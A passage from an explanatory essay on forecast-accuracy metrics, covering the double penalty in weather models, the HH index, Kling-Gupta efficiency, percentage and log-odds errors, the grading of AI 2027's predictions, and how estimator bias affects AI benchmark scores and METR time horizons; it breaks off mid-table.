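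Meteorologists call the cause the double penalty. If a model forecasts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalizes the forecast twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the model put it. A forecast with no storm is penalized only where the storm occurred.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the MSE as A²(1 − cos φ) when a forecast shifts a wave-shaped feature of amplitude A by an angle φ of its cycle. According to the paper, a 50 km shift produces 1,600 times as large an MSE for a thunderstorm system as for a wave of planetary size. That figure uses an approximation for small shifts, and the full formula gives about 1,300.

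A forecast that leaves the wave out has a mean squared error of A²/2. By the same formula, forecasting the wave at full strength gives a larger error once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, or about 33 km for the thunderstorm system. The paper's rule of thumb puts the threshold higher, at a position uncertainty of about half a wavelength.

Subich and colleagues derive the smoothing from the same algebra as the rule σf = ρσo, applied separately to features of each size. At every size, MSE is lowest when the ratio of forecast amplitude to real amplitude equals the correlation between forecast and reality. Small features are the hardest to predict, so the model shrinks them most. When they trained a coarser version of GraphCast, the amplitude ratio for temperature waves about 400 km long closely followed the correlation throughout training.

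Subich and colleagues change one term of the squared error. For features of each size, the mismatch in pattern contributes 2σfσo(1 − ρ), which falls when σf falls. They replace σfσo with the larger of σf² and σo², so that shrinking the forecast no longer lowers the penalty. They trained the existing GraphCast further with this loss, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and tested it on the weather of 2022.

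The new version predicted the strength of tropical cyclones much better. Five days ahead, both versions put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's cyclones, the original predicted weaker storms than the reference weather analysis showed. The new version removed this bias without increasing position errors.

Subich and colleagues also report that the effective resolution of five-day forecasts improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. The first is the scale at which the original model loses a quarter of the real variability, while the second is the scale below which the new model has more variability than reality.

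Sharper forecasts usually have a higher RMSE. *FastNet* (2025), which applies the new loss to another weather model, describes choosing a training schedule that reduced blurring while limiting the increase in RMSE. But averaging several sharp forecasts can remove most of this increase. When Subich and colleagues averaged sets of nine forecasts with different starting times, the RMSE of the average was about the same for the original and the new GraphCast. A user who wants the mean can therefore calculate it from sharp forecasts, but can't recover the missing storms from a single smooth one.

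Forecasts can miss extremes for reasons other than the loss function. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) compared four models on ten tornado events. Seven days ahead, the forecasts were generally biased towards conditions less favourable to tornadoes, but the size of the bias depended on the model and the variable. The four models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. The GraphCast experiment is better evidence of that effect because it changed the loss of one existing model.

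In AI forecasting, the same algebra implies that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump but is unsure of its date will minimise squared error by predicting a gradual rise. That forecast may have the lowest expected error in each month, but it does not show that the change will be abrupt.

### The HH index

Mentaschi and colleagues recommend replacing RMSE with an index that Hanna and Heinold proposed in 1985:

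HH = √[ Σ(f − o)² / Σfo ]

Normalised RMSE divides the squared errors by Σo², which is the same for every forecast. The HH index divides them by the sum of forecast times outcome, which is smaller when the forecasts are low. So if two forecasts have the same squared error, the lower one usually has the worse HH.

In the wave-model test, the index reversed the ranking of the two settings that Mentaschi and colleagues set out to compare:

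| Quantity | Setting | Bias | Normalised RMSE | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | ACC350 | +2.1% | 0.2864 | 0.3460 |
| Wave height | BJA | −4.6% | 0.2800 | 0.3502 |
| Wave height | TC | −11.9% | 0.2798 | 0.3634 |
| Mean period | ACC350 | +1.5% | 0.2424 | 0.2505 |
| Mean period | BJA | +1.0% | 0.2485 | 0.2574 |
| Mean period | TC | −8.4% | 0.2395 | 0.2604 |

TC, which underestimates the most, is first on normalised RMSE and last on HH for both quantities.

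But the HH values for wave height don't fit the stated formulas. If n is the normalised RMSE, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that Σfo is at least (1 − n)Σo², so HH cannot exceed n/√(1 − n). For ACC350, the published value is 0.3460, above the limit of 0.339. The other two wave-height values also exceed their limits. Mentaschi and colleagues may have averaged the index over storms or buoys instead of pooling the data.

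The reversal itself is still plausible. If Σfo falls in proportion to the average forecast, TC's HH should be about 5% higher than ACC350's for wave height and 4% higher for mean period. The published gaps are about that size.

Mentaschi and colleagues derive that HH is lowest near zero bias, but they assume that unbiased forecasts and outcomes have about the same standard deviation. Without that assumption the result changes. If a forecaster multiplies every forecast by α, then

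HH² = αE[f²]/E[fo] + E[o²]/(αE[fo]) − 2

Setting the slope to zero gives

α = √(E[o²] / E[f²])

HH is lowest when the scaled forecasts have the same mean square as the outcomes. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so an unbiased forecast that varies more than the outcomes has a larger mean square than they do. Scaling it down until the two match minimises HH but makes the forecast too low on average.

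HH, the index that is supposed to correct RMSE, still ranks an underestimate above an unbiased forecast in the artificial series that Mentaschi and colleagues use to show the fault in RMSE. They do not report HH for this series, but their definitions give 0.421 for the unbiased forecast and 0.417 for the forecast that is 13% too low. HH is lowest when the forecast is cut by about 8%, compared with 15% for RMSE, so here it removes only about half of the underestimate that RMSE prefers.

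HH can also favor forecasts that are slightly too high. Adding a constant to an unbiased forecast raises RMSE. But if the outcomes have a positive mean and the forecasts have some scatter, adding a small positive constant lowers HH, because it increases Σfo faster than it increases the squared error. In the invented benchmark example, HH is lowest when the forecasts are 1.8 points too high. This bias lowers HH by less than 1%, so it would matter only when two forecasts have nearly equal scores.

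HH does little to correct the preference for forecasts damped towards the average. In the same example, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The unbiased forecast with the lowest RMSE has a standard deviation of 14, and the one with the lowest HH has 14.4. In the artificial series, a constant forecast at the average outcome has an HH of 0.19, far better than either forecast that varies. When the mean is large compared with the spread, HH is almost no help to a user who needs realistic variation.

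### The Kling-Gupta efficiency

Gupta and colleagues suggested another score, which compares the correlation, the spread and the mean with their ideal values:

KGE = 1 − √[ (ρ − 1)² + (σf/σo − 1)² + (mean f/mean o − 1)² ]

A perfect forecast scores 1. The spread of the forecasts appears in only one of the three terms, and that term is zero when forecasts vary exactly as much as outcomes, so damping no longer improves the score. Gupta and colleagues wrote that their main aim was to expose the problems of MSE, and that they did not set out to present a better measure.

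KGE and RMSE rank the 2025 benchmark forecasts differently. The Metaculus community did better than the AI Digest survey on RMSE (11.4 points against 12.3) and on HH (0.157 against 0.183). But by the formula above, the survey has the better KGE, 0.79 against 0.59, because its forecasts vary about as much as the outcomes, while those on Metaculus vary only about two thirds as much.

*Kling-Gupta linear regression* shows that fitting a linear model by KGE gives the ordinary least-squares model with its slopes divided by ρ. The predictions keep the same mean and the same correlation with the outcomes, but vary as much as the outcomes do. The paper also proves that no fitting method can maximise both KGE and NSE unless the correlation is perfect.

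Fitting by KGE raises MSE substantially when outcomes are hard to predict. In a simulation in the paper with a million training cases, the correlation was 0.29. The variance was 4.36 for the outcomes, 0.36 for the least-squares predictions and 4.36 for the KGE predictions. By the paper's formulas, the KGE predictions have an MSE 55% higher than the least-squares predictions and 43% higher than a constant forecast. With no correlation at all, KGE still favors predictions that vary as much as the outcomes, although this variation is only noise. It also gives no basis for choosing whether the predictions should rise or fall with the predictor.

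KGE also solves only part of the problem with extremes. When forecasts have the full spread, Gupta and colleagues' two slopes both equal ρ. With a correlation of 0.86, forecasts are still too low for very high outcomes, although less so than forecasts tuned by MSE. The drawback is that very high forecasts are now too high on average.

Another weakness of KGE is that errors can cancel in its terms for mean and spread. Suppose four outcomes are 20, 40, 60 and 80. One forecaster predicts 16, 32, 48 and 64, which is 20% too low each time, so multiplying these forecasts by 1.25 would make them perfect. Another predicts 15, 50, 75 and 60. Each of these errors is a quarter larger than the first forecaster's, but two are too high and two too low. The second forecaster therefore has the better KGE, 0.81 against 0.72, despite the worse RMSE, 13.7 against 11.0.

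KGE values are also easy to misread. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) show in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that always forecasting the average outcome gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of 1 − √2, about −0.41, if its undefined correlation counts as zero. Several studies had treated any KGE below 0 as worse than forecasting the average. A KGE above −0.41 also does not guarantee a lower squared error than that constant forecast. The Kling-Gupta predictions in the simulation have a KGE of 0.29 but a much higher squared error than the constant forecast.

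The same error can score well on one scale and badly on the other. Knoben and colleagues added a constant to the measured flow of several rivers and treated the result as a forecast. For a river with steady flow, a 39% overestimate had a KGE of 0.61 and an NSE of −0.95. For a river with very variable flow, a 97% overestimate had a KGE of 0.03 and an NSE of 0.96. The scores differ because KGE compares the bias with the average flow, while NSE compares it with the standard deviation. Weighting the spread term five times as heavily as the others raised the second river's KGE from 0.03 to 0.81, so the choice of weights can determine whether the same forecast looks useless or good.

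### Reporting the parts separately

A study of storm surges shows how a new combined score can bring back the problem of choosing weights. In *Assessing storm surge model performance*, Campos-Caba, Alessandri, Mentaschi and colleagues (2024) simulated sea levels in the northern Adriatic from 1987 to 2020 and compared them with records from six tide gauges. They tested three set-ups. The first used a simple model of the sea with coarse wind data. The second also used coarse wind data, but with a more detailed model that represents the sea's layers. The third used the detailed model with much finer wind data.

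The average RMSE was 0.077 m for the simple model with coarse winds, 0.075 m for the detailed model with coarse winds and 0.079 m for the detailed model with fine winds. According to the paper's abstract, RMSE favours the simple model, but these averages put the detailed model with coarse winds first. Either way, the set-up with fine winds comes last by a few millimetres. It reproduced the highest surges better at most gauges but mistimed peaks slightly more often. The researchers had removed the mean from every series before comparing them, so no set-up could gain from a lower mean, and RMSE favoured the smoother simulations only because they were damped.

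To reward realistic peaks, Campos-Caba and colleagues first compare the percentiles of simulated and observed levels, regardless of when each level occurred. On this measure the fine winds did best at every gauge, with an average difference of 0.004 m, compared with 0.011 m for the simple model. But a simulation with all the right levels in the wrong order would score perfectly, so the researchers add this difference to the ordinary mean absolute error. The fine winds have the best combined score at four of the six gauges. At the other two, they produced surges that were too high, although the researchers suggest that the gauges' positions may be partly responsible.

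The combined score weights timing errors and errors in the distribution equally, and another weighting could change the ranking. Campos-Caba and colleagues justify their preference partly on the grounds that the set-up with fine winds is more sophisticated. That is a reason to expect it to do better, but not independent evidence that the new score is right.

Hodson and colleagues avoid having to choose weights by reporting the components of the MSE. For the 2025 benchmark forecasts, these components show why Metaculus has the lower RMSE. Figures are in squared percentage points and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

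| Part of the MSE | AI Digest survey | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 42.9 | 24.3 |
| Mismatch in spread | 0.1 | 35.4 |
| Mismatch in pattern | 109.4 | 69.7 |
| Total | 152.4 | 129.3 |

Metaculus has the smaller mismatch in pattern, 2σfσo(1 − ρ), only because its forecasts vary less. The correlation ρ is 0.81 for both groups, so the smaller mismatch does not reflect better knowledge of which benchmarks would see high scores. Metaculus's mismatch in spread offsets most of this gain, and nearly all of its remaining lead comes from its smaller bias.

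Metaculus did better for a user who wanted the lowest squared error on these four benchmarks, but the survey did better for one who wanted to know how far apart the scores would be, because its mismatch in spread was almost zero. Metaculus overestimated the FrontierMath score by 19.1 points, which accounts for 71% of its total squared error. Without FrontierMath, Metaculus's RMSE would be 7.1 points and the survey's 14.2.

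## How do units, normalisation and weighting change which forecast looks best?

The four benchmarks in the 2025 survey all use percentage points, so their errors can be averaged directly. When a comparison mixes percentages with dollars, counts or hours, the errors must first be converted to a common scale. The conversion determines how much a miss on one question counts relative to a miss on another, so it can change which forecaster scores best.

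### One divisor for every case

Normalised RMSE is usually RMSE divided by the mean, the range or the standard deviation of the outcomes, which for the four benchmarks are 69.1, 41.3 and 16.8 points. The AI Digest survey's RMSE of 12.3 points becomes 18%, 30% or 74%, depending on the divisor, and Metaculus's 11.4 points become 16%, 28% or 68%. Metaculus's figure is always 8% lower than the survey's, because dividing every forecaster's RMSE by the same positive number doesn't change their ratios or their order.

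The choice of divisor determines what counts as a large error. Dividing by the mean makes sense if the quantity has a natural zero and a miss of 5 matters less when typical values are around 500 than when they are around 10. Dividing by the standard deviation compares the forecaster with someone who always predicts the average outcome, because that person's RMSE equals the standard deviation. The range depends only on the highest and lowest outcomes, so it is unstable in small samples. Without FrontierMath, the range of the benchmark outcomes falls from 41.3 to 9.4 points, and the survey's RMSE rises from 30% to 152% of the range.

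Normalising can change the order if forecasters answered different questions, because their errors are then divided by different numbers. Suppose one forecaster has an RMSE of 10 points on benchmarks with an average outcome of 80%, and another has an RMSE of 6 points on benchmarks with an average outcome of 30%. Dividing each RMSE by the average outcome gives 12.5% for the first and 20% for the second, so the first now ranks higher. The order can also change if the divisor depends on the forecasts, as it does in the HH index.

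### A different divisor for each case

Percentage error divides each error by the actual outcome, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the absolute values of the results. Forecasters turned to such measures partly because series with large values can dominate RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite a reanalysis of the M-Competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. Five of those series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

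MAPE reverses the ranking of the two groups that forecast the benchmarks. Metaculus has the lower mean absolute error (9.3 points against the survey's 10.1), but the survey has the lower MAPE (13.1% against 17.3%). Metaculus made its largest miss on FrontierMath, and the survey made its largest on Cybench, where the outcome was twice as high. MAPE divides each error by the outcome, so a point of error on FrontierMath counts twice as much as a point on Cybench, or four times as much if the errors are also squared.

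Normalising case by case therefore weights the cases. Someone who prefers percentage errors here is claiming, in effect, that a miss of 10 points is worse on a benchmark where models score 40% than on one where they score 80%. That may be reasonable, but it needs an argument. The reversal also depends entirely on one benchmark, FrontierMath, without which Metaculus is well ahead on both measures.

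### Why percentage error favours low forecasts

If the outcome is positive and the forecast can't be negative, an underestimate can be off by at most 100%, and a forecast of zero is always off by 100%. An overestimate has no such limit. For example, a forecast of five times the outcome is off by 400%.

Suppose a company's revenue next year is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $40 billion. The best forecast depends on the error that the forecaster wants to minimise:

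| Expected error to minimise | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | $23.3 billion |
| Absolute error | $20 billion |
| Absolute percentage error | $10 billion |

A forecast of $10 billion has an expected percentage error of 42%, compared with 50% for $20 billion and 133% for $40 billion. The lowest forecast scores best because MAPE divides each error by the outcome, which gives low outcomes more weight. The best forecast is the median of the possible outcomes after weighting each by one over its size. Here the lowest outcome carries more than half the weight, so it is the median. Forecasters who know they will be ranked by MAPE therefore have an incentive to report less than they expect.

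This preference comes from uncertainty about the outcome. Once the outcome is fixed, misses of equal size have equal percentage errors. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. Even specialists have confused the direction of the asymmetry. Hyndman admits in Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors* that he and Anne Koehler got it backwards in a paper, probably because they thought of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. They had defined error as outcome minus forecast, so the error is negative when the forecast is too high.

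One attempted fix, the symmetric MAPE, divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 100, the forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5% and the forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%, so the higher forecast scores better. Hyndman sees little point in using it and considers the argument about symmetry unhelpful, because the right scale depends on the problem.

### Logarithms and log-odds

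Log error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the outcome. A forecast of twice the outcome has a log error of +0.69, and a forecast of half the outcome has a log error of −0.69. This scale suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue, because every doubling is the same distance on it. In the three-outcome example, the best forecast under squared or absolute log error is $20 billion. Log error is undefined if the forecast or the outcome is zero.

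Log errors also add up, which helps to explain the survey's miss on revenue. The median forecast of $16 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, against an outcome of $30.4 billion, has a log error of −0.64. The survey gave respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI notes that it used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the starting value they saw by a growth factor, the error splits into two parts:

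ln(16/30.4) = ln(4.7/6.4) + ln(3.4/4.75) ≈ −0.31 − 0.33

Part of the miss comes from the outdated starting value in the survey materials, and the rest comes from expecting growth of 3.4 times instead of 4.75 times. On this assumption, the outdated value accounts for almost half of the miss. Epoch AI also considers it only part of the explanation.

Benchmark scores are bounded at 0% and 100%, and both percentage error and log error treat a miss near one bound differently from an equal miss near the other. The median Cybench forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the forecast missed by 24% of the outcome. In terms of unsolved tasks, the forecast was 38% and the outcome was 18%, so the same miss is 111% of the outcome. Percentage error favours low forecasts, so applying it to the share of unsolved tasks favours high forecasts of the score.

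Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and swapping successes for failures only changes the sign. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. The scale suits benchmarks whose scores follow a logistic curve over time, because log-odds then rise by the same amount each month. A logistic curve is a particular S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the ceiling.

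Calculating log-odds requires knowing the highest achievable score. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified questions are flawed. If no model could legitimately score above 95%, the log-odds of a score p should use 0.95 − p in place of 1 − p. The survey's error on that benchmark then grows from 0.55 to 0.78, and Metaculus's from 0.78 to 1.19. If the maximum were 90%, Metaculus's forecast of 90.2% would exceed it, and its log-odds would be undefined.

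These choices are enough to change the leader repeatedly on the same eight forecasts:

| Mean absolute error, measured in | AI Digest survey | Metaculus | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10.1 | 9.3 | Metaculus |
| Percentage of the outcome | 13.1% | 17.3% | Survey |
| Logarithms | 0.143 | 0.151 | Survey |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100% | 0.54 | 0.51 | Metaculus |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 95% on SWE-bench Verified | 0.60 | 0.62 | Survey |

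Squaring the errors before averaging them gives the same leader in every row. Most of the gaps are small, which suggests that the two groups did about equally well on these benchmarks, although a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

### Scaled errors and skill scores

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by something other than the outcome. They tested standard measures on three series, including Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. Both of these contain exact zeros, so percentage errors involve division by zero. Their alternative compares each error with how much the series usually moves:

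scaled error = error / average absolute change from one period to the next

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average size of the forecasts' errors by the average size of the change from one value to the next in the earlier data used to fit the forecasting method. That average change equals the average one-step-ahead error of a "naive" forecaster who always repeats the latest value. A MASE of 2 means that the forecasts missed by twice as much, on average, as the naive method did on the earlier data.

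Within one series the divisor is constant, so MASE ranks forecasters the same way mean absolute error does. The constant divisor also helps with statistical tests. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) shows that MASE fits the standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several other criteria do not. Across series the divisor again acts as a weight, so errors count most on series that used to be stable.

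MASE is hard to apply to AI benchmarks because it needs a series of past scores, and a new benchmark may have only one or two. A substitute is to divide each error by the actual change in the score between the survey's opening and the outcome, which is the error of a naive forecast of no change. The survey's errors then average 0.24 of the change and Metaculus's 0.26. But OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open. With those later starting scores, the averages are 0.38 for the survey and 0.58 for Metaculus, so the size of the survey's lead depends heavily on the baseline. Hyndman and Koehler warn against dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for the same case, because that error can be close to zero.

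A skill score applies a similar idea to the whole set of forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines it as the improvement over a reference forecast, as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. A perfect forecast has an MSE of zero, so the formula becomes

skill = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the reference

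The survey has a skill of 0.91 and Metaculus 0.92 when the reference is a forecast of no change since the survey opened. Their skill falls to 0.46 and 0.54 when the reference is a constant forecast at the average outcome, as in the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. The order stays the same because both groups are scored against the same reference on the same benchmarks, but a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would think much better of both.

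Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The true skill of one relative to the other is zero, but the expected skill score over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.02 for 100 forecasts and −1 for four. The bias arises because the reference's MSE can be very small by chance, and dividing by it then gives a very negative score, while the score can never exceed 1. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two forecasters' scores, which does not have this bias. For the two groups here, the difference is 23 squared points in Metaculus's favour.

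### Three questions in different units

Respondents to the survey also forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.625%. The table compares this error with those for Cybench and revenue. Epoch AI reports the last row, and the errors in the other rows are calculated from its figures.

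| | Cybench | Revenue | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given when the survey opened | 35% | $4.7 billion | about 0.4% |
| Median forecast | 62% | $16 billion | 2% |
| Outcome | 82% | $30.4 billion | 0.625% |
| Error | −20 points | −$14.4 billion | +1.4 points |
| Absolute percentage error | 24% | 47% | 220% |
| Log error | −0.28 | −0.64 | +1.16 |
| Log-odds error | −1.03 | none (no ceiling) | +1.18 |
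| Absolute error / actual change | 0.43 | 0.56 | about 6 |
| Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome | 70% | 58% | 73% |

An RMSE of the raw errors would depend on the unit used for revenue. With revenue in billions of dollars, Cybench contributes about two thirds of the squared error. With revenue in millions, the revenue error becomes 14,400 and the other two questions contribute almost nothing.

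Of the two misses measured in percentage points, public concern is by far the smaller, but as a ratio it is the largest of all three. A forecast of 0% would have had a percentage error of 100%, less than half the median forecast's, even though it would have predicted that nobody would name technology. Such a small outcome also makes the percentage error unstable. In a poll of 1,000 people, three more mentions of technology would raise the outcome to 0.925% and cut the error from 220% to 116%. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and a forecast of 1% would have had an error of 60%.

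The comparison with a no-change forecast is just as sensitive. Epoch AI gives the starting value as 0.38% or 0.45%, depending on which months of polling the average includes, which makes the miss 5.6 or 7.9 times the actual change. With either value, a no-change forecast would have been much more accurate than the survey here, though much less accurate on Cybench and revenue.

The respondents' 80% intervals suggest yet another order, with revenue the worst miss and public concern the mildest relative to the uncertainty they stated. Only 58% of the intervals for revenue contained the outcome, compared with 73% for public concern. Only 111 people gave valid ranges for either question, so they may not represent everyone behind the median forecast.

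None of these scales is correct for every user. A company planning its spending on AI services might care about the ratio of forecast to actual revenue. A campaign that wants to know whether AI will decide an election might care about percentage points, and would read both 2% and 0.625% as "no". The choice of scale can affect which forecaster wins, which is a reason to make it before the outcomes are known. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard because he chose its scoring method and decided how its questions resolved.

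### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* makes dated predictions about quantities such as benchmark scores, computing power and company valuations. The AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 by converting each one into a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

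The headline result, that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, depends on the weighting. The project first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged only 53%.

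The forecasters prefer the category figures because they consider computing power less central than other areas. Most of their uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is about what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, and probably not a self-serving one, since the category figures make the scenario look less accurate. Weighting by category also makes sense because seven predictions about closely related quantities contain less information than seven unrelated ones. But it can give a single rough guess as much influence as several careful measurements.

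The category for AI research "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI software development, shows this problem. Uplift grew at only 17% of the predicted pace. In comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the grading, two of the forecasters explained that uplift is an educated guess and that they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. Uplift was lower than they had expected, but it had risen at a similar rate. An invented example shows how a mistake about the starting level can look like slow progress. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and the forecasters now believe that it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the scenario's starting point, uplift rose by 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, a pace of 17%. Measured from the revised starting point, it rose by 0.20, a pace of 67%.

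The same forecast can look fairly accurate when its error is measured against the outcome, but very poor when the actual gain is measured against the predicted gain. The scenario's mid-2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85%, and the outcome was 74.5%, so the forecast was too high by 10.5 percentage points, or 14% of the outcome. But the score started at 72%, so it rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, which is 19% of the predicted pace. The forecast looks worse on pace because that measure gives no credit for the 72% that was already known.

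The choice of reference path also matters. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of coding tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. On this measure, the project reports a pace of 1.04 against a central path from its 2025 model, but 0.66 against the path on its originally published graph, which contained an error. That gap is wider than the one between weighting by category and weighting by prediction.

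Averaging paces, like measuring bias, hides scatter because fast and slow items cancel. Lifland explained on Second Thoughts that a score of 80% for money was the average of revenue and valuation. Valuation had moved at 44% of the predicted pace, so revenue must have moved at about 116%. The scenario would have got the same score if both had moved at 80%, although both would then have been slow by the same amount. The average also depends on which pace is divided by which. If one item moves at half the predicted pace and another at twice the predicted pace, the mean ratio is 1.25, so reality appears 25% faster than the scenario. Dividing the scenario's pace by reality's also gives a mean of 1.25, so the scenario appears 25% faster than reality. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes this contradiction, and the standard deviation of the logarithms would show the scatter.

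Unlike an error score, a pace can be used to update a timetable. If progress continues at a constant pace p, an event set 24 months after the scenario's start arrives after 24/p months. That is 41 months at a pace of 58% and 29 months at 84%, so the choice of weights moves the date by a year. The project itself doubts that the pace will stay constant. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

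In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were aggregated, and used 75% for projections. At 75%, AI that a leading company would value more than its human software engineers for coding would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. The rise does not measure how much progress sped up, because the project had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing a slow item such as SWE-bench Verified raises the average, while removing items that were mostly on pace tends to lower it.

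The scenario's prediction about public concern was its biggest miss in the new grading. The forecasters wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier even though the poll result hasn't changed.

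## How do bias and variance trade off inside AI evaluation scores?

A benchmark score is an estimate of a model's true success rate, although anyone who grades a forecast of the score treats it as a fact. Evaluators can choose how to calculate this estimate. Some methods are right on average but vary a lot between samples of questions, while others vary less but are too high or too low on average. The MSE of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so a biased method has a lower MSE than an unbiased one whenever it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

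### A lower error can mean more missed alarms

Suppose a laboratory has promised extra safeguards for any model with a true score above 48 on a test of dangerous skills. A new model's true score is 50, so the safeguards should apply. The test result is unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

Earlier models scored 41 on average. An evaluator who doesn't trust a single noisy result might take a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the test result and one third on the earlier average. This combined score has an expected value of 47 and a standard deviation of 4.

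| | Test result alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | −3 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 4 |
| MSE | 36 | 25 |
| Chance of missing the crossing (estimate below 48) | 37% | 60% |

The mixture has the lower MSE because it reduces variance by 20 and increases squared bias by only 9. But its expected value is below the threshold, so it misses the crossing more than half the time.

Mixing in the old average has the same effect as raising the threshold, because the mixture exceeds 48 only when the test result exceeds 51.5. False alarms therefore become rarer too, falling from 37% to 18% for a model with a true score of 46. An evaluator who knows the weights can undo the change by comparing the mixture with 45.7 instead of 48, which brings the misses back to 37%.

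MSE does not depend on the direction of the bias. An estimate that is 3 points too high on average, with the same standard deviation of 4, also has an MSE of 25, but it misses the crossing only 11% of the time.

The mixture's bias is a third of the distance between the new model's true score and the earlier average of 41, so it grows with the model's lead. For a true score of 60, the bias is −6.3 and the MSE is 56, compared with 36 for the test result alone. The mixture has the lower MSE only for models within about 13 points of the earlier average, so it works worst for a model far ahead of its predecessors.

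### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Time horizons involve the same trade-off. METR gives AI models about 230 tasks from roughly 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a length, the time a skilled human needs for it. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. In an analysis from March 2026, METR describes how it fits a curve to these results:

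p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the AI model's chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each AI model has its own h and β, which are the values that make its observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty similar tasks don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

If a task's length equals h, then x is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer, since every doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β). The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

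80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time of the analysis, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

METR's curve has only two parameters per model, so its shape is rigid. According to an earlier note for METR, a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the model got better at tasks it usually fails. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. METR therefore accepts a somewhat wrong shape in exchange for estimates that vary less.

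Because of the same rigidity, failures on easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

This happens because the curve is fitted by likelihood, which treats a failure as a very large error when the predicted chance of success is close to 100%, and the logistic curve gets there very quickly as tasks get shorter. If the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, a failure adds −ln(0.001), or 6.9, to the loss, compared with 3.0 if it gave 95%. A shallower curve avoids the larger penalty, but it also crosses 50% at a longer task length. With squared error, the two penalties would be 1.00 and 0.90, so a few odd failures would affect the slope much less.

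### Why a penalty on steep slopes lengthened the horizons

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximised. Statisticians often use such penalties to accept some bias in exchange for less variance. This one made every curve shallower than the data alone would have, by pulling its slope towards zero, where task length would make no difference to success. METR calls the penalty a mistake and sees no good reason for choosing zero as the target.

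A shallower slope raises a strong model's estimated horizon and lowers a weak model's. Most tasks are shorter than the strong model's horizon, so its results determine the curve most precisely at lengths where it usually succeeds. The weak model's results do so at lengths where it usually fails, because most tasks are longer than its horizon. In the invented example below, the strong model passes 70% of three-hour tasks and the weak one passes 30% of ten-minute tasks, whatever the slope.

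| | Slope 0.7 (no penalty) | Slope 0.6 (penalty) |
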